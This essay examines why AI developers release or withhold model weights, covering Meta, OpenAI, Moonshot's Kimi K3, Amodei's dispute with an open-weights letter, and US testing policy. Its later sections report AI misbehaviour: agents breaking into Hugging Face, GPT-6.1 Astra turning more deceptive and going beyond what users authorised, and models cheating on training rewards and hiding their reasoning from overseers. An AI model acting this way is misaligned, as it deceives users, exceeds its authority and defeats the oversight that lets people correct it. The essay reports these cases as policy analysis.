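Meta offered the first Llama model only to approved researchers in February 2023, but someone leaked the weights within about a week. That July, it released Llama 2 and allowed most commercial uses. A year later it released Llama 3.1 405B, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained the policy of releasing model weights in an open letter.

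Zuckerberg's main argument was commercial. Meta does not depend on selling access to models, so it loses less than OpenAI would by giving them away. He also wanted to avoid relying on a competitor's AI the way Meta's apps rely on Apple's phones. On safety, he argued that governments and large companies have more computing power than smaller attackers, so they could use open models to defend against them. He expected Llama models to be the most advanced in the industry from 2025.

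That forecast was wrong. Llama 4 disappointed many developers in April 2025, and Chinese companies became the leading suppliers of open models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* reports that developers have made 151,448 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, 2.6 times as many as they have made of Meta's models.

In July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it published. He also told investors that some models had become too large for most outsiders to use, and that sharing them might mainly help competitors. This was only a partial reversal, since he had said in 2024 that Meta would stop publishing if a model's abilities made it irresponsible to continue. Meta already had high expectations of powerful AI in 2024, and its competitive position had changed more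 since then, which suggests that competition influenced the shift at least as much as those expectations did.

### Why OpenAI published gpt-oss

OpenAI moved toward releasing open models in 2025. In January, days after DeepSeek published R1, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open models. The company later postponed its own open model to run more safety tests, and Altman pointed out that it could not take the weights back once they were released. It released gpt-oss in August.

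OpenAI probably wanted an open model because of competition from DeepSeek. Tests of a deliberately retrained version of gpt-oss helped OpenAI decide that gpt-oss was acceptable to release. The testers expected that later open models might become dangerous, but OpenAI still released this one.

The Manhattan Institute complains that American companies release open models irregularly, so other businesses can't plan around the next one. But irregular releases have a safety benefit, because a company that hasn't promised another open model can more easily keep its next model closed.

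### Kimi K3

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights ten days later. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* (2026) presented it as the first open model with about three trillion weights. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that within three days the company had to stop accepting new subscriptions because it lacked the computing capacity to meet demand. Publishing the weights let other companies serve the customers Moonshot could not. This cannot be the only reason for the release, since Moonshot had also published earlier Kimi models.

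Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights, as it had promised. According to *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026), the model has 2.8 trillion weights and takes up 1.56 terabytes. Holding it in memory would take 20 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each, so most people have to use K3 through a hosting company. Moonshot wrote the licence with this in mind. A business that sells access to models and has more than $20 million in annual revenue needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. The licence for Kimi K2 had only required large companies to display the model's name.

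Willison found seven companies already offering K3, most at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. A developer can evidently publish weights and still try to earn money from large hosts. The licence won't stop criminals, who have no reason to obey it.

Moonshot's shortage of chips, its need for customers and its record of open releases are enough to explain the release. The company does not seem to have justified it with a forecast about AI.

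### The July letter and Amodei's reply

K3's performance alarmed American companies and officials, and the Trump administration considered acting against Chinese developers. In response, 25 companies and organisations signed an open letter on 24 July, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which urged Washington not to restrict open models. It had 235 signatories by 2 August (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply on 27 July.

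Amodei denied wanting a ban. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals. He and the signatories disagree mainly about what happens when open models become very capable.

| Issue | The letter | Amodei's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers and defenders | Defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, to detect and respond to threats | Wide access may help attackers at least as much, especially in biology |
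| Safeguards | More people can examine an open model, find its flaws and improve its protections | Developers cannot easily apply safeguards or monitor use |
| Recall | Released weights are beyond the developer's control, and altered versions are hard to trace | Nobody can withdraw released weights |
| Government action | Avoid premature restrictions and give researchers and startups more computing power | Test all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release |

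The letter's argument about defenders is strongest when attackers already have a capable model. It barely covers biology, which is Amodei's main example. His claim is about models more capable than most now available, so it depends on a forecast, unlike the letter's claims about competition and cost.

Amodei also uses scaling laws, but to support chip controls. In the statement on Anthropic's website, he argues that China makes few advanced chips and so cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. If loss depends on compute and both countries have equally good methods, the country with less compute will have worse models. But methods differ, and Kimi K2.5 came close to GPT-5 with far less compute. Amodei partly accounts for this by calling for action against large-scale distillation, which he thinks can bring Chinese models within a few months of American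 ones.

This argument for chip controls depends on continued scaling. If more compute stopped producing better models, the controls would no longer keep China behind, but they would still limit how many copies of a model it could run.

Self-interest could explain much of the disagreement, but business models alone do not explain who signed the letter. Nvidia sells chips to companies that run open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. Google and OpenAI also depend on closed models, yet they signed the letter over the following weekend.

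On 28 July, employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support work on tools for deliberately slowing the automation of AI research. Signatories included Amodei, Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. OpenAI had just endorsed open weights when Pachocki signed this warning about the speed of AI development.

### Whether open weights discourage investment

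Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argued against relying on open models, saying they reduce investment in AI. Scientific American quotes his warning that a world dominated by them could lead to "full AI communism".

The argument depends on how soon open models catch up. Suppose a company spends $10 billion to develop a model and earns $2 billion a month from it, after running costs, until an equally good open model drives the price down. If that takes seven months, the company earns $14 billion and makes a $4 billion profit. If it takes four months, the company earns $8 billion and loses $2 billion, so investors would be less willing to pay for the next model. Widespread open releases could then contribute to a scaling limit by cutting off funding for larger training runs.

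Closed developers have kept growing so far. Anthropic's revenue rose about sevenfold in the first nine months of 2026, although open models were only months behind. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reports that Anthropic's business customers kept paying premium prices. Many customers apparently pay for the best model, or for support and reliability, even when a slightly weaker model is much cheaper. Ball's argument could become stronger if open models narrowed the gap, or if progress slowed enough that customers stopped caring about the difference.

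Open models also lead the companies that host and adapt them to invest in chips and data centres, although these companies do not necessarily fund research on better models.

### What the US government tests

The US government has so far left open models out of its main testing programme. The programme comes from *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026. The order directs agencies to create a classified test of cyber capabilities and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order explicitly does not authorise any mandatory licence for releasing a model.

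Officials limited the programme to closed models in the detailed framework they showed to companies on 4 August. The order itself contains no such limit. The government has not published the framework, but Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that it covers only closed models with leading capabilities and national security risks, and does not clearly define either condition. The article also reports that nothing in the framework should restrict open models after their release.

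Officials had a practical reason to leave out Chinese models. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), a source explains that the framework relies on companies wanting the US government's approval, and "China doesn't care about that." This does not explain why American open models were also exempt. A likely reason, given in The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, is that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross also argued that fixed rules will not work because AI changes so quickly that formal regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours. Amodei also expects AI to change quickly, but he concludes that testing should be mandatory.

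The exemption excuses open models from testing before release, which matters most for them because a government can still act against a closed model later. That summer, after a dispute over a security vulnerability, export controls forced Anthropic to take its Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks. No government could have taken every copy of Kimi K3 offline.

Officials may still extend the policy to open models. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, reported that they were considering this, and Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reported that open models might have to undergo review if their capabilities increased sharply. People might already have downloaded the weights by the time a review began.

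### American responses to Chinese open models

Most of the debate in Washington has been about dependence on China. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes a November report from two House committees. The report found that open-weight models, most of them Chinese, accounted for 60% of the tokens Americans requested in August through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models. American models could cost up to 30 times as much per token.

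The share of OpenRouter spending that goes to closed models depends on how much more they cost than open models. They would receive about 95% if they cost 30 times as much, and 77% if they cost five times as much. OpenRouter's figures also leave out the many users who run open models on their own machines and the many who buy directly from companies such as OpenAI.

The House report was less specific about security. Uren calls that part "a bit handwavy" because it warns of risks that ordinary tests might not detect, which could be true of any AI system. The Manhattan Institute gives more evidence, citing a 2025 CAISI test in which DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used common tricks, compared with 8% for American models. However, OpenAI's gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as any DeepSeek model, so publishing weights does not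 make the weakness inevitable. The institute also notes that nobody has publicly found a backdoor planted by the Chinese state.

The administration has discussed several measures short of a ban. A Reuters report in Hindustan Times, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, describes a plan to make American companies publicly disclose their use of Chinese models. Three sources told Reuters that the plan was meant to discourage such use without angering industry or Beijing. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by October the government had not put Chinese open-model developers on its trade blacklist over distillation. None of these measures would do much to prevent misuse, because criminals would not disclose which models they use.

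The House committees also want the United States to build up its own open models, and the Manhattan Institute proposes a way to do it. Leading AI companies want Congress to protect them from antitrust lawsuits when they cooperate against security threats and model theft. Under the proposal, a company that claimed this protection would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent evaluators checked each one.

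The tests make this safer than a promise to publish everything. But each model would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to release, and not so good that it threatened the company's own business. The institute admits that the range of suitable models is narrow. That range depends on progress in China as well as in the United States. If the best Chinese open model is already good at exploiting software flaws, an American model that matched it at programming could be too good at exploiting them to pass the safety test. The company would then have to remove that skill, publish a less competitive model, or miss the schedule.

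### China's policy

China's government encourages open models. In August 2025 its cabinet, the State Council, published its "AI Plus" policy, which promotes AI throughout the economy. The policy supports open-source communities and encourages universities to count open-source work towards students' credits and teachers' achievements. A national AI safety framework published the following month warned that flaws in open models can spread to the products built on them.

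The House report describes the spread of Chinese models as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent. Official support is consistent with that, but companies such as Moonshot have their own reasons to publish, including the shortage of chips. The government does not appear to require them to publish everything, since Alibaba keeps its best models closed. If Chinese developers had enough chips to serve the world themselves, or overtook American companies, they would have less to gain from open weights and might publish less.

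### Closed models that developers held back

Developers of closed models face a similar choice about who gets access. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic instead gave access to more than 40 organisations so they could fix their systems. In Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), Logan Graham of Anthropic estimated that other companies would release similar models within six to 18 months.

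That forecast was central to the plan to give defenders a limited head start. Even Graham's shorter estimate was too long in at least one respect. About four months later, Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, which nearly matched Mythos Preview at building browser exploits and which anyone could download.

Critics suspected that Anthropic was withholding Claude Mythos Preview for publicity. Gizmodo's *Anthropic's New Model Is So Scarily Powerful It Won't Be Released* and *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* both compared the decision with OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, which some of Anthropic's founders had worked on. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* found that security experts took the model's abilities seriously but did not all accept the most alarming claims. Anthropic's warning could be true even if the company benefited from it. The comparison with GPT-2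 is also limited, because OpenAI had found little misuse of that model by the time it published the last version, while Mythos Preview soon helped Mozilla find hundreds of real flaws in Firefox.

OpenAI, by contrast, released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September with stronger protections, initially reserving its most powerful cyber abilities for trusted testers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the company's first model to reach the Critical level of cyber capability, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company had paused certain training for two weeks, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, and did not restart one large reinforcement-learning run until 28 August.

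Commercial pressure was strong at the time. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that both companies were preparing to go public, and Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) describes OpenAI as trying to regain the initiative.

Weeks later, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, its next version. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive in tests than the previous one and sometimes went beyond what users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up early. OpenAI found it hard to train a model to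 persist without also teaching it to ignore limits. OpenAI planned to keep refining the underlying model, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

Companies also keep models private for ordinary reasons, so an unreleased model is not necessarily one its developer considers too dangerous. In August, Anthropic disclosed that its staff heavily used an unreleased model, Model 2, which was noticeably better than its predecessors at many internal tasks. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying it trains many exploratory models it never intends to release.

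Some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to doubt whether their companies' strongest models can ever be released safely. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Some favoured keeping future models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. They worried mostly about control, saying that the models were getting better at cheating on their training rewards and hiding their reasoning. Because the sources are anonymous, outsiders cannot tell how common these views are.

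Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that its responsibility starts during training. The break-in at Hugging Face supports the first claim, since it involved models that OpenAI had not released. Internal use may be riskier than release in some ways, because a company gives its own models access to its code, its computers and the training of their successors. Keeping a model internal prevents outsiders from misusing it, but gives no protection if the model itself evades control. It also makes it harder for outside researchers to find out how large the danger is.

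### How much the forecasts mattered

One way to judge a forecast's influence is to ask whether the developer would have acted differently without it. Sutskever's reasoning in 2016 depended on the expectation that AI would become dangerous. Anthropic's plan for Mythos Preview depended equally on a forecast and on test results. OpenAI could have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra without any view about 2027, because the model had already failed its tests.

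Companies' commercial positions explain who publishes weights better than their expectations about scaling do. Meta, Moonshot and Nvidia all had reasons to favour open models that did not depend on the future of scaling. OpenAI returned to open weights in 2025 after DeepSeek's success, which explains the timing better than any change in OpenAI's expectations about AI would. Tests then seem to have affected which models companies would release, and with what restrictions.

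These judgements rely heavily on what companies chose to disclose. A company is more likely to announce that it withheld a model for safety than to admit that it released one early because a rival was ahead, so the public record probably understates the influence of competition.
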